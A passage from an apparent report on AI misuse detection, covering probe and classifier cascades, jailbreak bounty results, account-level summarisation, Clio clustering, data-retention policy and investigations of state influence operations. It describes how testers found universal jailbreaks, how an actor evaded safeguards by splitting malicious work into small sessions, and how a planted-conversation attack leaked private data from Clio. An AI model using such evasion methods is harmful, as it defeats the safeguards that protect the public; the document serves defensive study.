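where z_t is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, and the sum runs over all the tokens s in the exchange. A token with a low score gets almost no weight, so the probe can rate the innocent opening as innocent at no penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight and a heavy penalty, because in actual use one alarm cuts off the rest of the answer. The averaging keeps a single odd word from triggering a refusal.

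In the final system, the probe screens everything. When its score crosses a threshold, the stronger classifier scores the exchange as well, and the system combines the two:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Each z is on a log-odds scale, where 0 means an even chance of harm. If the probe gives 3 (about 95%) and the classifier gives −1 (about 27%), the result is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2, or about 77%. The system blocks the answer if the result is above the threshold that staff have chosen. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Two classifiers that both work from the text make the same mistakes more often, and Cunningham and colleagues gained much less by combining those.

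The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. With c1 close to zero, C = 0.055 × 1 = 0.055, about one eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction, and a more than 40-fold reduction from the original exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

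The table compares the four systems. Costs are relative to the old pair of classifiers.

| System | Relative cost | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

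Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a method that got the system to answer all eight questions at half the detail. At the old system's rate, testers would have found between three and four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so this result is not decisive either. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems taken together. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in them in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. If nothing had improved, a result that good would occur only about one time in twenty. However, Anthropic changed the rewards and half the questions between rounds of testing. Expert testers outside the reward programme also later found universal jailbreaks for the cascade that had no probe, though only with substantial effort.

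The final system refuses about a third less traffic than Anthropic's newer build of the two-classifier system, which refused 0.073% of real traffic. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% came from the small 2025 sample. The final system also refuses more than either of the two systems developed in between. This may be partly because its probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, as Cunningham and colleagues found. The final system's largest and best-supported improvement is its lower cost. A developer that can screen all its traffic for about 1% extra has little financial reason to leave any of it unscreened.

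### Biology and cyber classifiers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI also uses two tiers, but its first tier screens for subject, while Anthropic's probe tries to pick out harmful exchanges from the start. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes fast classifiers that check whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cyber security. If it does, a language model trained to reason about safety compares the answer with a written list of threats and blocks the answer if it falls into a high-risk category. Screening by subject should miss fewer disguised requests within those subjects, but it also sends harmless conversations, such as biology homework, to the more expensive model.

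For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that work on activations, as Anthropic's probe does. It introduced them with two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue. A false alarm therefore delays the answer briefly. OpenAI also trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so the two are less likely to fail on the same request.

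OpenAI blocks ordinary users from getting some kinds of help with troubleshooting virus experiments, the kind of help that seemed to matter most in Zhang and colleagues' study of novices. Vetted researchers can apply for wider access.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, measured the effects of this strictness. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%. These were test questions about biology, and the refusal rate for harmless requests across all of OpenAI's traffic would be much lower, but a working biologist is likely to notice the change.

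Google DeepMind's most detailed account covers cyber attacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google has since put into its public products. Their system lets a request through if the probe's score is low, flags it if the score is high, and consults a language model only if the score falls in between. This made fewer errors than the language model alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. Because the probe costs almost nothing to run, that saving implies that the system consulted the language model on only about 2% of requests.

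Long inputs caused the most trouble. A probe that averages its scores over a whole document can miss a few dangerous lines because they hardly change the average. Kramár and colleagues got better results from probes that use the highest score anywhere in the text. The version they chose averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so a single odd word has less effect. Training on long documents would also have helped but would have taken more than ten times the resources.

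Kramár and colleagues' probes judge only the user's input, and the researchers say their techniques do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. An accurate probe that takes little compute will catch many careless or unskilled users. Anthropic's argument that its system can resist skilled attackers depends on the rest of the system and on continued attacks by paid testers.

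ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google DeepMind's own card from February 2026, reports that this later model had reached an alert threshold for cyber capabilities but not the Critical Capability Level, and that Google kept its mitigations active.

The three companies' results cannot be ranked because they use different measures. Anthropic counts vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, SecureBio measured the share of test requests that OpenAI's system refused, and Google DeepMind reports an error rate that combines misses and false alarms. The tests also covered different subjects. All three companies use the same basic design, in which a check that needs little compute runs on most or all traffic and one that needs more runs on a small part of it.

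### Topics, refusals and retraining

Each topic a developer adds to the list brings its own false alarms. Anthropic says in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* that its classifiers "focus narrowly on specific harms". Extra refusals were 0.38% for chemical weapons and 1.74% for the broader weapons list, which suggests why, although the two lists differed in more than breadth. Cyber security is harder still, because harmful requests overlap with defensive work and, as Kramár and colleagues point out, look somewhat like everyday programming, which is far more common. Policy writers can help by splitting "cyber attacks" into narrower activities. OpenAI, for example, restricts large-scale searches for flaws and the chaining of several exploits but allows much other security work.

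Someone also has to decide how many harmless requests the system may refuse. Sharma and colleagues first limited false alarms, for example to an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from a public collection, and then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. Kramár and colleagues also gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. Researchers can plot how many attacks a system catches at each refusal rate, but which rate is acceptable depends on how bad a missed attack would be and on who bears the refusals.

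An average refusal rate over all traffic hides how unevenly refusals are distributed. On a service with ten million requests a day, a rate of 0.05% means 5,000 refusals a day. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions than on traffic as a whole. A chemist who is refused every week may switch to another company's model, which would barely change the overall rate. Trust-and-safety teams are used to handling appeals and complaints, so they are well placed to notice such problems and propose new entries for the permitted list.

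The developer has to retrain a classifier when testers find a new weakness, the written rule changes or a new model comes out. A classifier that works from text can protect more than one model, but a probe works for only one because each model has its own pattern of activations. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model. Using a probe saves money on every conversation but adds work to every release.

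Automated tests cannot show on their own when a classifier has become outdated. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a team relying on them may end up with a system that does well only on those tests, and they recommend having people attack the system regularly. They also advise testing the complete product, because ordinary software bugs had let harmful answers through during development. Sharma and colleagues caution against retraining on whatever attacks come in, because low-quality examples can make a classifier worse. Staff should first confirm that an attack draws a harmful answer from an unprotected model.

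Another problem with machine-written examples is that they reflect researchers' assumptions about abuse and those built into their models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest training data closer to real traffic as one possible improvement. Investigators can supply some of this data because they know how offenders phrase requests, how they spread a project over several days and what they ask for just before the dangerous part. OpenAI already uses investigators' work to test its monitor. It runs the monitor on borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that its technical investigations team wants the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour that nobody has yet observed. Specialists in biology and cyber security check the examples.

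A real case is most valuable for testing if no classifier has trained on it. Cunningham and colleagues followed this principle when they compared probes, using only attacks by testers whose work was not in the training data. Investigators who hand over a rare case of attempted catastrophic misuse therefore have to agree with the researchers whether to use it to train the next classifier or to test it.

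## Turning flagged traffic into cases

Blocking an answer deals with only one exchange. It does not show who was asking, whether they will try again from another account, or whether they got similar help earlier in words that no classifier caught. Developers therefore examine traffic after a block, as well as traffic that was never blocked. They use it to build a *case*, a set of exchanges, usually from one account or a few linked ones, that someone reads as a whole and then closes or passes on for action.

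In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus more transmissible. Although the classifier also blocked all the related exchanges, staff investigated further, partly because the application placed the work at a military research institute. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), they found a platform through which dozens of life scientists were accessing Claude from countries that Anthropic does not serve.

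### From a flag to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes how the company handles flagged biology traffic. Monitors run on every product that uses its frontier models. If a filter flags a response as unsafe, the system blocks it, which triggers an automated review. People join the review "when needed", a term OpenAI does not define. They can suspend the account, investigate the user further and, in egregious cases, notify the police. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes much the same process in *Risky Business* and adds that OpenAI watches social media for newly discovered weaknesses.

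OpenAI rehearsed this on models such as o3, which were still below its High threshold for biology, and used the experience to fix problems in human review. In July 2025, it activated the full safeguards for ChatGPT agent, an assistant that can operate a web browser, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent had crossed the threshold. OpenAI later also treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High.

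The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a Wall Street Journal report from July 2026 that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since the previous summer. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts, but only after the users had received the answers.

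Anthropic has published more about the stages between the flag and the decision. Classifiers score exchanges as they happen. Staff then look for patterns of violations by account, and Anthropic compares each account's activity with typical use to find unusual activity such as sudden spikes. Language models summarise the account's activity. A reviewer checks the summary against the exchanges, then closes the case, warns the user or bans the account. Threat intelligence investigators take the most serious cases and compare them with outside material, such as public code repositories and reports from other companies.

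Reviewers of biology cases need to know both biology and abuse, and few people do. OpenAI ran into this shortage when it recruited testers. Most people good at breaking safeguards could not tell whether an answer about biology was harmful, and most biologists had never tried to break a safeguard. For its most sophisticated tests, OpenAI paired people from the two groups.

### Why most flags are false

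The imaginary service described earlier handles 10 million exchanges a day, 10 of them truly dangerous, and its detector catches 90% of those. In this version, the detector wrongly flags only 0.05% of the harmless exchanges, about the share of real traffic that Anthropic's probe-based system refuses. A second review then keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. These numbers are illustrative.

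| | Truly dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 10 | 9,999,990 |
| Flagged by the detector | 9 | about 5,000 |
| Left after the second review | about 8 | about 50 |

Specialist review would hardly be possible without a second review stage to filter the detector's flags. About one in 560 of the detector's flags is correct, compared with about one in seven of those that survive the second review. If each flag takes a specialist 20 minutes, checking all the detector's flags would occupy about 210 people working eight-hour days, while checking the 58 or so that survive the second review would occupy fewer than three.

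The last row of the table is based on the assumption that the second stage can separate the detector's correct flags from its false ones. Suppose the second stage is another language model reading the same text. It may wrongly flag only 1% of harmless exchanges in ordinary traffic, but the 5,000 it receives are the virology homework and security exercises that the detector wrongly flagged. If it keeps 40% of them, reviewers face 2,000 false flags. Shared errors do have one advantage, which is that the detector has already missed most of the dangerous exchanges that the second model would miss, so the second model may keep all nine that reach it.

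In June 2025, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that biological misuse called for "near perfection", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). According to Futurism, he added that neither 99% nor even "one in 100,000 performance" would be enough. If he meant missed attempts, a detector that missed one in 100,000 would miss one every 27 years at ten attempts a day. Nobody could confirm that rate, because doing so would take hundreds of thousands of real attempts. If he meant false alarms, a rate of one in 100,000 would still produce 100 a day in this example.

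Heidecke also wanted human monitoring to catch what automated detection misses. But reviewers cannot read 10 million exchanges, so an automated system has to select what they see. Reviewers can catch what a classifier misses only if something other than that classifier selects some of the exchanges they read.

Grouping flags by account is an easy way to start. A simple rule would open a case at an account's third flag. Somebody who makes five dangerous requests, each with a 90% chance of detection, has a 99% chance of reaching that threshold. But false flags cluster on the same users, as refusals do, so the rule would also regularly send working scientists to the reviewers. If false flags fell at random, the rule would discard nearly all of them. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, somebody who sends 100 harmless messages a month would have about a 5% chance of at least one flag, but only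 about a 1 in 50,000 chance of three or more.

Other facts about an account can help separate them. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic mentions a bird flu researcher who used rented servers in the United States and a private email service with an automatically generated username. Another account shared its internet connections with a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. Plenty of people with nothing to hide use private email and disguise their location, so these signs can help prioritize a case but aren't enough to decide it.

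Investigators can also start with accounts instead of flags. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Requests that look ordinary one at a time

Counting flags doesn't help when no single exchange would be flagged. In the case Anthropic labels GTG-27006 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group"), a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses. The customers were probably the Russian government and defence industry. The shopping list included German-made magnetometers, several thousand space-grade solar wafers and oxygen systems for aircrew.

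Claude helped find intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong, wrote requests for quotes in English, Chinese and Russian, and drafted tender specifications. Automated agents collected prices for about 40 items per tender. This is ordinary work for a purchasing department, and Anthropic says the requests seemed "individually mundane", which made the activity hard to identify.

The tasks looked more suspicious when read together. Emails described the buyer as working for an unnamed research organisation but gave Russia as the delivery destination. Another task was to calculate price markups along a route through other countries that would hide the destination. The user's briefings to a director openly described the route as a way around European trade controls.

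"Individually mundane" fits the quotes and supplier searches but not the briefings. A reviewer would probably have closed the case after opening a request for a quote, but would have needed little more than one briefing to see the problem. Reading the whole account makes it much more likely that somebody finds the document that explains the rest. Even then, Anthropic could not confirm that the final customer for some of the orders had any link to the Russian state. The case concerned trade controls and conventional weapons, but a person equipping a laboratory for a biological weapon would also have to send suppliers many routine emails.

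Some users deliberately split harmful work into smaller pieces. An Iranian actor, GTG-30006, built surveillance software through a series of harmless-looking web-development requests. Claude refused nine out of ten of the actor's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the actor broke the work into smaller sessions.

In another case, even a complete conversation contained little evidence of fraud. The operators of GTG-15001, a network of more than 20 dating apps, had Claude play over 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real people within two weeks in April 2026. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. The operators defrauded customers by telling them that the invented people were real and charging them for messages. Neither was visible in any conversation, so an investigator had to know what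 the apps promised their users to recognize the fraud.

Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* makes a similar argument about AI agents that do scientific work. An agent may fetch a paper, summarise a dataset, write a script and compare two genetic sequences without producing any objectionable output, and still be moving towards something dangerous. The article recommends that supervisors follow the agent's plan as it develops, including its requests for more access and its departures from the original task.

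### Summarising an account

No reviewer can read thousands of exchanges to find one revealing briefing. Anthropic's method for this dates from October 2024, when the company let Claude operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website may come from somebody testing the site or from a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* that a classifier that gives each exchange a single score cannot tell the two apart.

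Their method works at two levels. At the lower level, a language model reads a prompt and its answer, which together may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and include images. It writes a structured summary of a few hundred tokens that covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world as a result, and details such as the language used. At the upper level, a model reads hundreds of these summaries at once, usually from a single user. It describes the kinds of use they show and the harm that might follow, and cites the exchanges that best illustrate each point.

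The instructions to the model also define tiers of harm, with examples, and the model assigns a tier that determines which reports a person should read. The model must also flag clearly harmful use even if no definition covers it. Because of this rule, the system flagged attempts to buy precursors and components for explosives, which were not in the definitions.

A reviewer starts with the report on the whole account. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer opens the cited exchanges and then a random sample of the others. The citations let the reviewer check the model's reasoning quickly, and the random sample helps show whether the model cited only the worst examples. The summaries are as sensitive as the conversations, so Anthropic restricts access to both in the same way.

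Members of the Safeguards team tested the lower level by comparing summaries with the original exchanges, which came from internal testing and real use. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. At that rate, an account with 200 exchanges would have about eight summaries that were not accurate enough, and one of those might cover the exchange that shows harm.

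The evidence for the upper level is thinner. Sumers and colleagues found the account reports "highly reliable" in practice and adjusted the instructions by comparing the model's harm ratings with reviewers' judgements, but they published no figures. The reviewers had also read the model's report before forming a view, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The worst behaviour the system found outside known testing was a little advertising spam on online marketplaces. It is much harder to know whether the system would recognise a patient attempt at a biological weapon, although the team was already extending the method to cyber attacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

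According to the credits, Sumers led the research, Agarwal and a colleague built the infrastructure, and five others led the policy and enforcement work, including the design of human review. Enforcement staff designed part of the method, and their judgements became the standard for measuring the model. The results appeared on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog.

### Searching across accounts

Someone who spreads a project over 50 accounts may look harmless in each one. Anthropic's second tool for detecting this, Clio (now called Anthropic Insights), groups conversations by subject across many users (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

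A model first extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details. Software converts the topic descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar topics lie close together, and groups them into clusters. Another model gives each cluster a title and a short summary. Clio then arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start at "writing assistance" and narrow down to requests for help with a dark comedy.

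In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% into the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, processing 10 million conversations a day would cost about $4,900 a day.

For general research on how people use Claude, Clio applies four privacy measures. The models that summarise conversations and clusters are both told to omit private information. The software also discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any cluster summary that still contains private details. A check on 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final summaries.

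Safety runs drop some of these measures. An investigator may want to see a cluster of only four accounts, so these runs keep small clusters and skip the final privacy check. Staff can also trace the results back to individual accounts. Privacy therefore depends mainly on who has access, which Anthropic limits to a small number of authorised people.

Anthropic has used Clio to find abuse that was not visible in single conversations. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke a rule, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed the accounts. Trust-and-safety staff review suspicious clusters by hand, and at the time of the Clio paper, Anthropic did not ban anyone based on a cluster alone.

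The tool can also reveal a classifier's mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two correlated fairly well (0.71). Where they differed, the classifiers often flagged job applications, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They also missed many translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison treats the Claude model's rating as correct, so it cannot reveal errors that the model and the classifiers share.

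Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. This is a serious limitation for monitoring catastrophic misuse. Clio can uncover a network of accounts or a weak spot in a classifier, but one person making an unusual request from one account will probably be missed inside a larger cluster.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested Clio's privacy measures by attacking a copy they ran themselves, using artificial medical conversations mixed with real ones from a public collection. The attacker knows a person's age, sex and one symptom, and plants conversations designed to land in the same cluster as that person's conversation and make the summary disclose their illness. In the conditions most favourable to the attacker, this worked for up to 65% of targets, and the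 attacker was almost never wrong when it named an illness. The model that checks summaries for private details failed to detect major leaks.

Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack would be but acknowledged the general risk. It said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026, it opened the tool to some outside researchers, published summaries from that pilot, and reported that independent auditors could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider that a researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, could plant conversations and then read the summaries.

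The attack exposes fewer people as the dataset grows, although it was just as precise with 100,000 conversations. It also requires the attacker to see the output, so it threatens the published research summaries much more than the safety runs. Only a few employees see the results of the safety runs, and users have to trust those employees.

### Zero data retention

Every method that looks beyond one exchange needs stored records of earlier ones. Some business customers have *zero data retention* agreements, under which the developer stores neither their prompts nor the model's answers. Classifiers can still score each exchange as it happens, but nobody can review it later. Clio's safety runs exclude trusted organisations with such agreements.

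Offenders have used this gap. The platform in the virus case sent its traffic through a service with zero data retention to hide the content. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with the same arrangement.

Anthropic had been reconsidering its retention rules since early 2026. According to its roadmap, it finished an internal report in March and began a larger project instead of setting another dated goal. The new rules took effect on 9 June 2026. Under *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days for its most capable class of models, including Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The change affected only organisations that had zero data retention, because Anthropic already stored everyone else's exchanges.

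Anthropic argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets through, and an espionage campaign may consist of steps that each look like normal work. To address the privacy concern, Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records every access. Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless a system has flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them.

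Keeping records for thirty days is also a compromise for detection. If someone works on a weapon for a year, only about a twelfth of their record is available at any time, unless an early flag preserves more. The rule therefore retains the smallest share of history for persistent attackers, who matter most in a safety case.

Many companies objected. Banks, law firms and drug makers hold material they may not freely show to outsiders, such as privileged legal documents and reports on drug safety. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also mentions that when another company will hold a firm's data, the firm has to notify clients and rewrite contracts. Promising that Anthropic's reviewers will be few and careful does not help a customer whose own rules forbid any outside reader.

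OpenAI took up the issue on 19 August. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explained a new system, Private Safety Processing, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's position with Anthropic's. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) described this as a retreat under pressure from customers. In both systems, software looks for patterns across stored exchanges without requiring the developer's staff to read them.

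| | Who holds the exchanges | Who reads a flagged exchange | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rule of June 2026 | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The content |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form with keys that only the customer has | The customer | The type of alert and its severity |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | The customer | The customer | Not specified in the announcement |

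These systems work well when the customer is honest. A bank's own security team knows which employee runs authorised attack simulations and can clear a false alarm in minutes. If a thief is using a password stolen from the bank, the bank has more reason than anyone to want to know quickly.

They also suit a dishonest customer. If the customer is a reseller that hides its clients, as in the virus case, an alert sent to the customer warns the offender. OpenAI still receives the type and severity of each alert and can use them to decide on enforcement. But "biology, high severity" can describe either a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme, and specialists cannot read the exchanges to tell which it is. A customer that wants to appeal can share the exchanges, so a refusal to explain may become evidence.

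OpenAI makes one exception to zero data retention: it keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report them. It names no similar exception for suspected work on biological weapons.

Developers can limit the risk by choosing carefully who gets these terms, which moves part of the work from reading traffic to vetting organisations. Anthropic offers them only to "eligible" customers. In its September report, Anthropic called data retention one of the "necessary ingredients" of safe access to its models in biology. But the same month, it gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new safeguards were ready, and it planned to introduce those in phases from the autumn. Until a customer moves to the new system, nobody at Anthropic can look back through that customer's exchanges for a case like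 GTG-27006.

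## Investigating state hackers and influence operations

Closing one account does little if its owner, or the organisation they work for, has several more. In the most serious cases, investigators therefore try to find out who else is involved, who directs the work and what it has achieved. Many of the cases that developers have described in most detail concern state hackers and *influence operations*, which are deceptive campaigns to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. None of the operations below did damage on the scale that OpenAI's framework calls severe, but they are included because an investigator would have to follow a weapons project in much the same way.

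### From one account to a network

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, partner organisations and public material. In one case, the research project All Eyes on Wagner, which studies a Russian mercenary group, tipped off Anthropic about a network in the Central African Republic. Anthropic then found a Russian-speaking user in the capital, Bangui, who was using Claude to produce pro-Russian items for a local radio station.

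The investigator next looks for anything the first account shares with others, such as an email address, a server or an unusual way of working. Anthropic connected about 70 news websites, each posing as an independent local newsroom, to a single Claude account because they all ran on the same hosting set-up. The timing also suggested that the sites were connected. The domains were registered within a ten-week period, and on 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

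Similar slogans are weak evidence of a link, because genuine supporters of a cause repeat each other's slogans. A shared private server is much stronger evidence because it is harder to explain innocently. Several weak links are also stronger evidence together if no single innocent explanation accounts for them all.

Evidence from outside the lab can strengthen a weak link between accounts and a hacking group. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a group of Chinese-language accounts that drafted deceptive emails and worked on malicious software. The address used to register at least one account had reportedly also been used to send such emails to victims. The activity overlapped with that of a hacking group that the security company Volexity tracks as UTA0388. Volexity had no access to ChatGPT's records, which showed OpenAI part of the preparation, but it had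 concluded from the attacks that reached victims that the group used language models. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Volexity based this on the pace and variety of the attacks and on some nonsensical decisions.

*Attribution* is a judgement, with stated confidence, about who is behind an activity. It may be as broad as a country or as specific as an organisation, a person or the client who paid. OpenAI found Korean-language accounts whose working hours and subjects matched what security researchers know about North Korean hackers, but it did not attribute them to North Korea because it could not confirm the link independently. For the 70 news sites, Anthropic named a French advertising agency but could not establish who its customers were. Both labs express confidence in words such as "likely" and "high confidence" without attaching probabilities,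 so a reader cannot tell whether they mean the same thing by them.

### Three influence operations on ChatGPT

Sometimes a suspect supplies much of the evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign critics. In mid-October 2025, the user also asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

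The progress report contained claims that investigators could check. It mentioned a hashtag, which OpenAI's staff found in posts on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv from late October onwards. One X account that used the hashtag in November had spent several days in January insulting a Chinese dissident and a human-rights group. The user also described a website that published private information about dissidents. OpenAI had linked that site in 2024 to Spamouflage, a long-running operation that Meta had attributed to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The link to Chinese law enforcement therefore has support beyond what the user typed.

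Many of the user's other claims were impossible to check from outside, and OpenAI said it could not prove or disprove all of them. For example, the user said that officers had posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident, and that forged US court papers had been used to try to get a social media account removed. People also write status reports to impress their superiors, so the reports are better evidence of what a unit was trying to do than of what it achieved.

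In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One posed as ordinary Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. OpenAI thought its operators probably worked for a private technology company with provincial government clients. The other group produced comments and cartoons against American tariffs and technology policy. Its users also asked about protests, petitioners and police incidents, as people in China's public security system might, but OpenAI could not identify their institution.

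OpenAI tied the second group to a set of X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had exposed their data. ChatGPT hadn't written any of those posts, so OpenAI relied on how the accounts behaved. The accounts reposted and amplified accounts from the tariffs campaign, and accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. Every account that quoted it was created in late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X appears to have suspended them all for its own reasons. This is fairly good evidence of coordination. OpenAI also found an image that an older Chinese operation had used, but didn't consider that enough to connect the two operations.

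OpenAI had an interest in this case because the campaign targeted it and because it needs data centres. It acknowledged that the debate about data centres is legitimate and did not exaggerate the campaign's success. But proof that the accounts were fake has no bearing on whether data centres raise household bills, and readers could easily confuse the two questions.

In the third case, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026), investigators followed AI-written promotional posts to the website of the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" in Israel. The site published an index of national sovereignty that favored Russia. Investigators checked 36 articles that carried experts' names and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, including one on migration that the site credited to an Australian professor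 of food science.

An article on the site about Germany mentioned the "Svetofor coalition". Germans called that government the "traffic light" coalition because of its parties' colours, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. Somebody had therefore probably used software to translate the article from a Slavic language. The ChatGPT users wrote in Russian and told the model to hide any sign of it. OpenAI concluded that the accounts very likely originated in Russia but did not name an organisation. It also could not determine the role of a few real people in Israel who seem to have represented the institute at conferences.

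ChatGPT had written posts and replies and drawn some logos, but it had not produced the articles or the index. A reviewer who looked only at the posts about the institute would have taken them for ordinary marketing, much as in the Moscow purchasing case.

### How far the messages spread

OpenAI and Anthropic both grade influence operations on a six-point scale that Nimmo devised in *The Breakout Scale* for comparing operations as they happen. The scale relies on what outsiders can observe, such as how many platforms are involved and who repeats the message. The examples in the table are the labs' own ratings.

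| Category | How far the operation spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | The two campaigns about American technology |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | The 70 news sites |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The International Burke Institute, at the lower end |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat the message | The radio campaign in the Central African Republic |
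| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people repeat it | A Russian campaign in Latin America, described below |
| 6 | It prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None of these cases |

The ratings involve some judgement. OpenAI put the June campaigns in Category One, although it reported that the data-centre group's comments appeared on multiple platforms, which would fit Category Two better. Anthropic put a fake-news operation in Bangladesh in Category Three. The operation's videos appeared on three platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence of an audience beyond the channels that carried them, which also looks more like Category Two by Nimmo's definition.

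Most of the operations reached very few people. By late November 2025, no video that OpenAI found from the campaign against Takaichi had more than four views, and the most popular image on Pixiv had 108. Some of the evidence was already gone because, according to the user, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. But engagement with the wider effort was also low by the user's own figures. Of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 (less than 0.3%) got over 300 shares or comments.

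A small natural experiment suggests why. A user connected with Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, generated seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most successful got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least successful got 57 on an account with 827. The same model wrote both posts from the same prompt, so the accounts' existing audiences probably explain most of the difference. Six posts are not many, but the result fits the other evidence that AI makes text easier to produce without providing an audience for it.

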